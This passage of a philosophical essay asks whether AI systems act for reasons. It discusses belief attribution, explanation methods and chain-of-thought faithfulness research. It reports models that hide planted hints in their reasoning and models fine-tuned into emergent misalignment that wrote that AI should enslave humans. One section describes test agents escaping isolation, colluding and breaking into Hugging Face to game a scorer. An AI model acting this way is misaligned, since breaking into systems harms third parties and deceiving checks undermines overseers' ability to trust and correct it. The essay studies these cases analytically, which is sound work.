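A model with a settled belief about the patient should therefore answer all three questions consistently. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. They did this for 500 patients, 500 cases from a game of hidden roles, and 500 cases from social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were harder to predict, and often needed to be surer of an outcome before they would bet on it. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models, but add that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

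Even if artificial agents have beliefs, it does not follow that they act for reasons. The woman who crossed the road had two reasons that would each have predicted her crossing, but she acted on only one of them. If either would have been enough, she would still have crossed without the dog, so removing it would not show which reason she acted on. A follower of Dennett then has to say that there is no fact about which reason it was. This is hard to accept about the woman, who walked straight past the newspaper shop, but there may be no such fact about a machine.

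An explanation such as "it recommended the test because it thought the disease likely" may also be true of one conversation without being true of the model in general. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a case depended on which stretch of reasoning preceded them.

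### Recognising a reason as a reason

Others think that no amount of successful prediction would be enough. *Machine Intentions* summarises Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that machines cannot act because action requires intentions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* mentions philosophers who think that robots will only ever follow pre-programmed rules and cannot appreciate reasons. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes a similar objection to systems that work by optimization. It says that norms do not govern these systems, even though we can use norms to evaluate them. For example, a teacher can mark a calculator's answer wrong even though the calculator was not trying to get it right.

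Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, gives an argument that acting for reasons requires some awareness of them. Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him, and he favours her because he believes that she is rich. He also thinks that rich people are never impressed by favouritism, so if he is right, favouring her defeats his purpose, but he can't help himself. His belief that she is rich causes his behaviour, but her wealth is not a reason for which he favours her, because he does not see it as counting in favour of doing so. Similarly, if a fault in the cleaning robot's software made it spin whenever it recorded that a room was clean, the record would cause the spinning without giving the robot a reason to spin.

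Butterfill uses the term "Mentalists" for philosophers who explain an agent's reasons by her state of mind. He argues that they should require the agent to have some understanding of how a consideration could justify her act. On Hieronymi's account, the agent also treats something as a reason. Like Dray's calculations, this need not involve deliberation.

The opposing view, which Butterfill calls Teleologist, explains reasons by the function of the act. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. For a Mentalist, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason because of something in his mind, such as a belief that she likes them. For a Teleologist, it is his reason because buying lilies normally cheers someone up only if she likes them. In Ruth Millikan's version, which Butterfill simplifies, this depends on history. Earlier gifts of this kind succeeded because the recipients liked lilies, and that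 success helps explain why Ashwin buys them now. Butterfill notes that Dennett aligned his own view with Millikan's.

### Acting with a purpose but without a reason in view

Butterfill thinks that both sides are right, but about different kinds of action. Actions done for reasons occur partly because the agent is aware of her reasons as reasons. Other actions are *information-based but unreflective*. They occur because they are a reasonable way for the agent to achieve some purpose, even if the agent cannot think about reasons. People act like this too. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without having considered whether he could reach it in time or whether the driver might see him and wait.

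His main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learns that pressing a lever delivers sugar solution, which it likes. The experimenters then make the rat ill, which gives it an aversion to the solution, and keep it away from the solution until it has recovered. When the rat has the lever again, it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes sugar. It stays away from the bowl and stops pressing only after some solution has arrived.

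If an association between the lever and the sugar controlled this behaviour, the aversion should have weakened the pressing from the start. Butterfill thinks the best available explanation is that the rat pressed the lever to get sugar and did not yet know it was averse to sugar. So the rat acts with a purpose, although it probably cannot think about its reasons as reasons.

Some machines may be like the rat. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a program for certain outcomes, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to them. Suppose a cleaning robot trained this way slows down on wet floors because doing so prevented falls during training. If staying upright is one of its purposes, a Teleologist can say that the wet floor is its reason for slowing down. We would have some evidence of this purpose if the robot found other ways to stay upright when slowing down was not enough.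 It is less clear how to repeat Dickinson and Balleine's test, because the robot may have no aversions that could differ from its goals.

The wet floor would then explain the robot's slowing down because it makes slowing down a good way to stay upright. Oversleeping does not explain missing a lecture in this way. But the robot would still not be acting in the light of the wet floor, as the woman acts in the light of the dog. Butterfill illustrates what is missing with the example of Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha although he knows that bad driving will not impress her. Tom's act is irrational by his own standards, and a Teleologist cannot explain this by the conditions in which such driving normally succeeds. The robot can slip on a wet floor, but it cannot be irrational in Tom's way because it has no view about what it ought to do.

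### Language models

Unlike the robot, which cannot put its reasons into words, a language model can produce reasons for almost anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories imply that *language agents*, which combine a language model with stored notes and plans, can have beliefs and desires. Such an agent might record that a café closes at five, consult the note while planning an afternoon, and arrange to be there by four. Because its notes are in ordinary language and its designers meant them to work roughly as beliefs and desires do, it is natural to describe them as beliefs and desires. The paper allows that a theory that ties belief closely to how human minds are built may not support this conclusion.

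*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a reason to resist it. If Lucy finds the name "Peano" on a web page and starts using it, she implicitly defers to the page's writer about which person the name refers to, even if she has no explicit beliefs about the writer. The paper argues that language models cannot have even implicit intentions of this kind, so their words have no meaning. If that is right, it is hard to see how the agent's note could be a belief about the café, even if the agent reliably arrives before closing time.

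One possible reply comes from Millikan, who thinks words can be about something by having the right function. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Grindrod has applied this idea to language models, but points out that even if Grindrod is right about the words, it does not follow that the model uses them intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

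*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic. It says that a language model can hold a demanding conversation only if it tracks the other person's reasons, and asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own. But a system can track a reason without being able to act on it. The man on the telephone can work out what his brother will do whenever the astrologer advises him, but her advice gives the man himself no reason to sell anything. A model could stand in the same relation to everyone's reasons. The paper itself notes that a language model can analyse a problem at length and remain entirely passive.

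In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a system without feelings could in principle have a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They do not think any current system has either, and expect that developers would have to build these capacities in deliberately. Researchers have long built simpler reasons into machines, and for some of these machines we can say exactly what the reasons are.

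### Reasons written into the design

A *belief-desire-intention agent*, or BDI agent, is a program that stores information about its surroundings as beliefs, has goals that serve as desires, and commits to plans, which are its intentions. Its designers write the plans and the conditions for using each one. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) shows how to produce reasons explanations automatically from such a design. His method uses beliefs, desires and *valuings*, which are preferences for one option over another, because people use these concepts to explain their own choices.

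In his example, an agent wants coffee and can get it in three ways. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The coffee in Ann's office is free and decent, but the agent can get it only when she is there. Coffee from the shop is good but expensive. The designers arrange these options in a tree, with the goal of getting coffee at the top, the three options below it, and the steps for each option below that.

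Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and the agent has money. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the program starts from that action and works up the tree. It collects the goals the action served, the conditions that made it possible, and the conditions that ruled out other options. For each option that was open but not taken, it adds a preference. It leaves out the general goal of getting coffee because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative. The full explanation has six factors.

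If the question is instead why the agent fetched its own card *rather than a colleague's*, the program leaves out whatever applies equally to both cards and any choice made higher up the tree.

| Factor | Why it is in the full explanation | Does it stay when the question mentions the colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants kitchen coffee | Fetching the card served this goal | No, because either card would serve it |
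| It has its own card | It could not otherwise fetch it | Yes |
| A staff card is available | Kitchen coffee requires one | No, because this holds for either card |
| Ann is not in her office | This rules out her coffee | No, because it concerns where to get coffee |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Both were available | Yes |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Both were available | No, because it concerns where to get coffee |

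If the person asking does not mention an alternative, the program keeps every factor that matters for at least one possible alternative. In this case that brings back all six factors, because the person might have wondered why the agent did not go to the shop.

Bridges argued that we can understand why someone baked a cake without knowing why he did not buy wine instead. Winikoff's program always also explains why the agent took one option rather than another, but this is partly because of how it finds preferences. The basic version counts whichever option the agent took as preferred to any other available option, so it would report a preference even if the agent had chosen between two equally good options at random. Designers can add the values behind a choice, such as price and quality, to the tree, and the explanation can then include why the agent preferred one option.

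Winikoff tested the explanations on people he recruited online. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But participants preferred the contrastive explanations in only two scenarios. They preferred the full ones in two others, and there was no significant difference in the last two. One contrastive explanation gave the robot's reason for using a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suggests that people may have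 wanted to know that it was ready.

The results on understanding were weaker. People who received contrastive explanations said they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios, which could easily be due to chance. Winikoff measured how well people thought they understood, not whether they could predict what the robot would do in a new situation. In two scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system had done what it should than people who received the full explanation. He suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. A full list of reasons may also give people more to disagree with.

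*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes a design that contains principles as well as goals. The designers write down defaults, such as that a patient's explicit wishes should be followed, and rank them for cases where they conflict. These defaults are much like the brother's principle about astrologers, except that anyone can look them up, whereas the man had to infer the principle from what his brother said and did.

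### Intentions inferred from behaviour

Many trained agents contain no list of goals that anyone could look up. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to explain such an agent by watching it, without needing to know its program or what its developers rewarded.

Suppose the agent works in a simulated kitchen. The person who wants the explanation first chooses some simple descriptions of its situation, such as "the soup is ready" and "the agent is holding a plate". They then use a record of the agent's behaviour to estimate how often it takes each action in each situation and what usually happens next. The result is a *policy graph*, in which each point is a situation and each line shows the probability of moving from one situation to another by a given action.

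We can learn from such a graph that the agent usually picks up a plate when the soup is ready. Like knowing that Cromwell tended to be inspired by other people's ideas, this shows that the behaviour is typical, but not what its point is. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore have the person suggest desires that the agent might have, such as delivering soup. Their method calculates a number for how strongly the agent intends to fulfil a desire at any moment, and can explain an action by how it furthers or hinders the goal.

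Dray worried that we can invent a principle that calls for any act, and a person with a policy graph could invent a desire in the same way. The method guards against this by measuring how well the proposed desires fit the recorded behaviour. If much of the behaviour shows no apparent intention, the person can look for other desires or describe the situations differently. A setting also controls the trade-off between how reliable the explanations are and how much of the behaviour they make interpretable.

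Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues admit that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous and may not be completely right. They defend it as practical because people constantly explain events this way. In earlier work on policy graphs, researchers used the graphs to build substitute agents that choose their actions from the recorded probabilities, and these behaved much like the originals. A method that relies only on behaviour should ascribe nearly the same intentions to a substitute and its original. Dennett could accept this if the substitute was as predictable as the original in new situations. For a Mentalist, a good fit with behaviour may not be enough, because a Mentalist would want to know whether either agent was aware of a reason to deliver soup.

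### What is left to understand

A programmer might put a belief-desire-intention agent in charge of a house and give it a plan to sell if an astrologer recommends it. If the astrologer does and the agent sells, the man on the telephone can read the goal, the belief and the plan in the program and check that they caused the sale. He may think this is a ridiculous way to manage a house, but he would hardly complain that he can't see what the agent saw in the advice, because as far as he knows it saw nothing in it. If he is still puzzled, he will ask the programmer why she wrote such a plan, and her answer will explain what she did.

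A complete reasons explanation of this agent therefore leaves nothing more to understand about its reasons, even though he has learned no more about the agent than he knows about his brother. His brother puzzles him because he assumes that anyone who follows such a principle must see something in it. If so, more facts of the kind in the program would not help him understand his brother.

Suppose that a trained agent sold the house and that the man has only a policy graph. The graph shows that the agent usually sells after an astrologer recommends it, and the desire that fits best is to avoid losses. But the astrologer may have recommended selling only when house prices were already falling, in which case the agent may have been responding to the prices. The man therefore has more to find out about this agent than about the programmed one. He could give it the advice when prices are rising,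 and if it sells, he will know more about what causes it to sell.

He doesn't know these things about why the agent sold, and learning them may be all he needs to understand the sale. There would be more for him to understand only if the agent, like his brother, took the advice to count in favour of selling. Neither successful predictions nor a history of training shows that it did. The programmed agent could answer his questions only by listing the factors in its program, and the trained agent might not answer at all. A language model would generate a long explanation of how the astrologer's advice supported selling, but that explanation might have had nothing to do with why it sold.

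## Whether a language model's stated reasons explain what it does

Suppose a language model in charge of the house sells it and gives the astrologer's advice as its reason. This explanation can fail in two ways. It may be false, like the neighbour's story about the newspaper, because the advice played no part in the sale. Or it may be true but leave the man on the telephone understanding this sale no better than he understood his brother's. Researchers who study language models have worked mostly on false explanations, because they can test for them.

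Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a text that works through a question step by step, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls such a text faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually used. That reasoning is hard to determine from the network itself, so researchers mostly look for signs of unfaithfulness in the model's behaviour. For example, a model may argue for "yes" on two questions that cannot both have that answer.

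### Planting a hint

In the most common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. She then asks again with a hint added, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, when C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference, and she checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. If the chain of thought gives only a plausible argument for C, it leaves out what probably changed the answer. The *faithfulness rate* is the share of changed answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

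The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, planted six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), apparently summarising the same study, gives a rate below 20%. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models were not omitting it for lack of room. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

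Young repeated the test on twelve newer or comparable models whose developers have published the trained networks. Across 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, he found 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They did so 35.5% of the time when the hint attributed the answer to the model itself in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when it cited a professor, and 79.4% when it attributed the answer to unauthorised access to the answer key. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So a chain of thought that mentions every suspicious influence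 may still leave out many ordinary ones.

These rates also depend on how researchers count. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. He thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit and he accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. He also scored the same responses with two methods. One first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement, and the other asked a language model whether the answer had depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the first method gave 97.3% and the second 53.9%. Most of the responses evidently mentioned the professor, but many did not present his opinion as the reason for the answer. Davidson would insist on this difference, since the woman who crossed the road could truthfully mention the newspaper shop without having crossed because of it.

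Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint, though answers that merely left out most of the reasoning would give the same result.

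Another difficulty is that a model may give the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. If the model switches to the specific wrong answer that the hint suggests, guessing is a much less likely explanation.

### What the reasoning contributes

A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still help to explain the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint could work in several ways, such as leading the model to write an argument it would otherwise have treated as flawed, or slightly biasing many steps in turn. In either case, the written argument could have helped to produce the answer, and the hint would explain why the model wrote that argument. The hint would then be an explanatory reason, and the argument would play roughly the role of a person's motivating reason.

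In other cases the argument contributes nothing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) discusses models that have settled on an answer before they write any reasoning, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on one. To test whether the reasoning matters, researchers can cut it short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the effect varied a lot from task to task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* adds that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. So the text a model writes is better evidence of how it reached its answer if it needed that text to solve a hard problem than if it could have answered at once.

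Researchers can also look for the causes of behaviour without planting anything. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI system search ordinary conversations for odd responses, then edit the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called "randomNum", and Gemma got the range of numbers wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although it did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the misleading names explain the mistake much as Iago's lies explain Othello's.

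### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the size of the sum, while others worked out that it ends in 5, and together they gave 95. But when someone asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

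Other models add in ways that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by manipulating these spirals with a "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circular representations of numbers. It introduces the idea with a person who pictures the months in a circle and sees that February is opposite August.

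Claude's description of carrying the 1 justifies the answer without reporting how Claude reached it. Hempel had cited a similar objection against Dray, that we can justify what we did by a principle that didn't influence us. Anyone who relied on the description could also wrongly predict, for instance, which mistakes Claude would make with longer numbers.

Still, Claude was wrong about its method, and a method is different from a reason. The woman who crossed the road probably doesn't know how her brain distinguished the dog from the hedge behind it, and any guess she made might be wrong. This would not cast doubt on her claim that she crossed because of the dog. Similarly, "because 36 and 59 make 95" may be a good explanation of why Claude answered 95, whichever method it used.

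### How people explain themselves

People do not always know why they chose something either. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that we often have no direct access to the causes of our judgements. In their study, passers-by mostly chose the tights on the right and denied that position had affected their choice. When someone asks us for a reason, we give one that would plausibly lead a person to act that way, and an onlooker might have guessed the same. Karvonen and colleagues report something similar about models that write out a chain of thought. The cause of many odd responses was hard to predict even from the chain of thought, which was in some cases unfaithful although nobody had planted a hint.

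Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the participants in many such experiments could not have known about the factor that influenced them, because it varied only between groups. For example, someone who sees a single arrangement of tights cannot tell what she would have chosen from another. In 1980 Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they solve a problem, but do much worse when asked afterwards about causes.

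These objections are a weaker defense of language models. The hint about the professor is part of the question, and the model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so the chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud than to remembering. If the critics are right about people, models that leave out the hint are doing worse than people would under similar conditions. But a fair comparison would require giving people the same questions and hints.

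Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, would place people and machines on the same scale. They think we explain our own actions as we explain anything else, by working out which hypothesis best fits the evidence. On their view this is always a kind of confabulation, though the evidence can constrain it more or less tightly. The woman has good evidence about her crossing, since she remembers being afraid and walking straight past the newspaper shop, while someone who has just chosen between identical pairs of tights has much less. Parr and Pezzulo add that hearing our own explanations can change what we believe about why we acted.

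Even if this is right, we might expect a person to have some evidence about herself that nobody else has. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether language models have such evidence about themselves. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and, using the same data, each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Earlier studies that used hints had mixed results, so the question remains open. But in this experiment, a model had no apparent advantage over an outside observer in predicting its own behaviour, which is roughly the position Nisbett and Wilson thought people were in.

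Training can make stated reasons more accurate. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that lets an observer predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. In one example, a model had been giving the answer its user preferred without admitting it. After training, it wrote reasoning that supported the opposite answer, then wrote that it was deferring to the user. Karvonen and colleagues had less success when they trained models to write general explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak observers make predictions but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

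### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Even if a model's stated reasons are true, we may not understand what it did. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 records of what these and other agents did, including their chains of thought, and concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

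Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string from a program by using a particular flaw in it. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs in the test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They soon discovered how to work out the strings without using the flaw, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for not using it. Many hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would show how the scorer worked.

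The main evidence about motive comes from 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An AI system read their records and tagged every reason for joining it could find, so one agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or the records of other agents | 89 |
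| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The system also chose a main motive for each agent. For about 60% of them, it was understanding the scorer or getting its code, and for about 30%, it was finding solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags carefully. They also say the two motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. Their analysis relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading.

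The tags also depend on chains of thought, which may leave out what motivated an agent. But the agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Many agents were already confident that no legitimate solution existed, so searching for one would have been of little use. Agents had also tried other ways to find out how the scorer worked, and some had risked failing their own tasks to do it. An agent that coordinated much of this work seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when it turned out to have no connection with the programs in the test. Dray would want this kind of evidence that an aim was really the agent's own.

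### Is the attack in equilibrium?

Dray's historian could work through most of the agents' calculation. The agents wanted to pass the test, could not do so honestly, and thought they would need to deceive the scorer, so they looked for information about it in a place that might have some. They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI was not using one that read the records, and the agents could have obtained perfect scores by handing in the strings they had already worked out. The explanation still works despite this mistake, just as Trevelyan's works despite Louis XIV's mistake about the civil war.

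But many of the agents also recognised that breaking into another company's systems was not part of their task. One noted this, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were breaking in, and concluded, "We should continue." The attack follows from the agents' reasoning only if we add a principle, perhaps that an agent may do whatever it takes to pass once honest means have failed.

This principle does not fit everything they did. One agent had gained access to an email account and considered using it to ask the owner of a private dataset for permission to see the data. It proposed this to the others, and when one of them vetoed it as social engineering, the first agent accepted the veto. Yet the agent that objected had itself earlier found a way into Hugging Face. Someone who follows its reasoning may be as puzzled as the man whose brother compares the prices of kettles but trusts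 an astrologer with his house.

The agents' willingness to help one another is also puzzling. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gain information that only others could use, so passing their own tests cannot have been their only aim. If they also cared about their peers, we would still want to know why they cared so much more about them than about the people whose systems they were entering. The investigators searched for agents that considered alerting a human and found only three to six, none of which did so. One researcher suggested that the agents might have taken their peers' requests as instructions because they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this suggestion, which would explain the behavior by the agents' training and not by their reasons.

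### Insecure code and abhorrent opinions

Training is an even more natural explanation of what Betley and colleagues called *emergent misalignment* in 2025. They *fine-tuned* several language models, that is, trained them a little further on a small set of examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with code that had security flaws. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, and some wrote that AI should enslave humans.

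According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), emergent misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear after training on secure code. Betley and colleagues also tried presenting the insecure code as material for a computer security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this changed the code's implied purpose but left the code almost identical, and that most of the effect disappeared. So the flaws in the code cannot be the whole explanation.

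One explanation is that training brings out a character the model can already play. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of network activity that it calls a "toxic persona". The pattern grew stronger as the share of incorrect training examples rose, starting from as little as 5%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened individual features like this in models that had not been misaligned, and obtained misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for likely sources of such features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material did.

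*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also intervened on the network. Removing a group of persona-related patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the patterns help cause the answers.

Not everyone thinks the model has taken on an evil persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the closer a question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, the more evil answers it drew. Distance and evil answers had an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training data. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over between these models. By contrast, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by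 Soligo and colleagues in which models trained on different narrow subjects ended up with nearly the same direction. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, since its answers to the same question in the same role vary more afterward.

### Training and reasons

Suppose a language model writes that AI should rule because humans are irrational. We can explain why it wrote this by its training or by the reason it gives, and it is not obvious how the two explanations are related.

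Explaining a model's answers by its training need not compete with explaining them by its reasons. The father learned his code from his own father, which explains how he came to hold it, but the code was still his reason for the killing. Similarly, if fine-tuning has given the model a settled outlook that leads to its answers, its training completes the explanation by reasons. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad example, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models come close to this case, since they gave harmful answers and also described themselves as misaligned.

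Other models gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. After training, their harmful answers evidently do not come from the principles they profess, so those principles are a poor explanation of the answers. If a person behaved like this, we might suspect hypocrisy and look for the principle he really acts on, but a model may have no such principle.

If a model never acts in light of anything, an explanation by its training *replaces* an explanation by reasons. Closeness to the training examples, for instance, could explain an answer the way oversleeping explains a missed lecture. But Li and colleagues' result does not by itself show this. A neighbour can predict from the day of the week that Jess will go to the hospital on Tuesday, even though her reason for going is to see her father.

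The security-course version suggests that training and reasons may explain different things. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes one account on which the insecure code is evidence about what kind of author would write it, and the model comes to write as that author would, on other subjects as well as code. Similarly, an actor who plays the father gives honour, in character, as his reason for the killing. Honour explains what the character did, but the actor says the line because he has learned the part. On this account, the irrationality of humans is a villain's reason for wanting AI to rule, and training explains why the model is writing as a villain. The paper contrasts this with the possibility that the broad change is merely a by-product of how training adjusts the network, in which case there may be no consistent character whose reasons we could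 give.

### What understanding these systems would require

On the view that knowing the reason for an action is enough to understand it, the main requirement is that the reason be true. If the professor's opinion changed a model's answer, and the model treated it as a reason, we understand the answer even if the model didn't mention the professor. Deferring to an expert is ordinary. This view also implies that we already understand the attack on Hugging Face if the tags are right. To understand a misaligned answer, we would first have to know whether any reason produced it.

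Dray's explanatory equilibrium also requires independent evidence for the principles. OpenAI could look for such evidence by giving the same agents tasks they can solve, or by telling them in advance exactly how the scorer works. If the agents then stopped looking for ways to deceive the scorer, the principle about honest means failing would gain support. Weckauff and colleagues' models that profess to be aligned but behave harmfully are out of equilibrium with their professed principles. If their answers to the same question vary without any relevant change in circumstances, it will be hard to find other principles that fit.

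Those who think we must see some good in an act to understand it would ask what was good about passing the test. Helping one's peers is recognisably good, but it is unclear what any agent stood to gain from a high score. If an agent could say only that passing was its task, its answer would be another bare "should", like Dave's thought that he should kneel in the road. Perhaps the agents were more like Radio Man, except that their training, rather than an odd state like his, led them to act. An interpreter might still see some good in passing the test, but this would not show that the agents saw it.

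Most people can imagine cheating in an exam that they cannot pass honestly, but re-enacting the agents' reasoning in this way may give only pseudo-empathy by Morton's test, because it would lead someone to expect the opposite of what the agents did. A cheating student is usually afraid that a person will catch him, whereas the agents took great trouble to deceive an automated scorer and seldom reasoned about hiding from people. They also showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, although a scorer that read everything would have seen those too. Winch would have the interpreter first learn the agents' practices, including how they made requests, promised to hold off and vetoed one another's plans.

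A reader who cannot imagine wanting AI to enslave humans may be experiencing empathic resistance. Or there may be no point of view behind the model's answer for him to resist. If the model would give a different opinion when asked again, he may be like someone trying to re-enact the reasoning of a person who acted on a whim.
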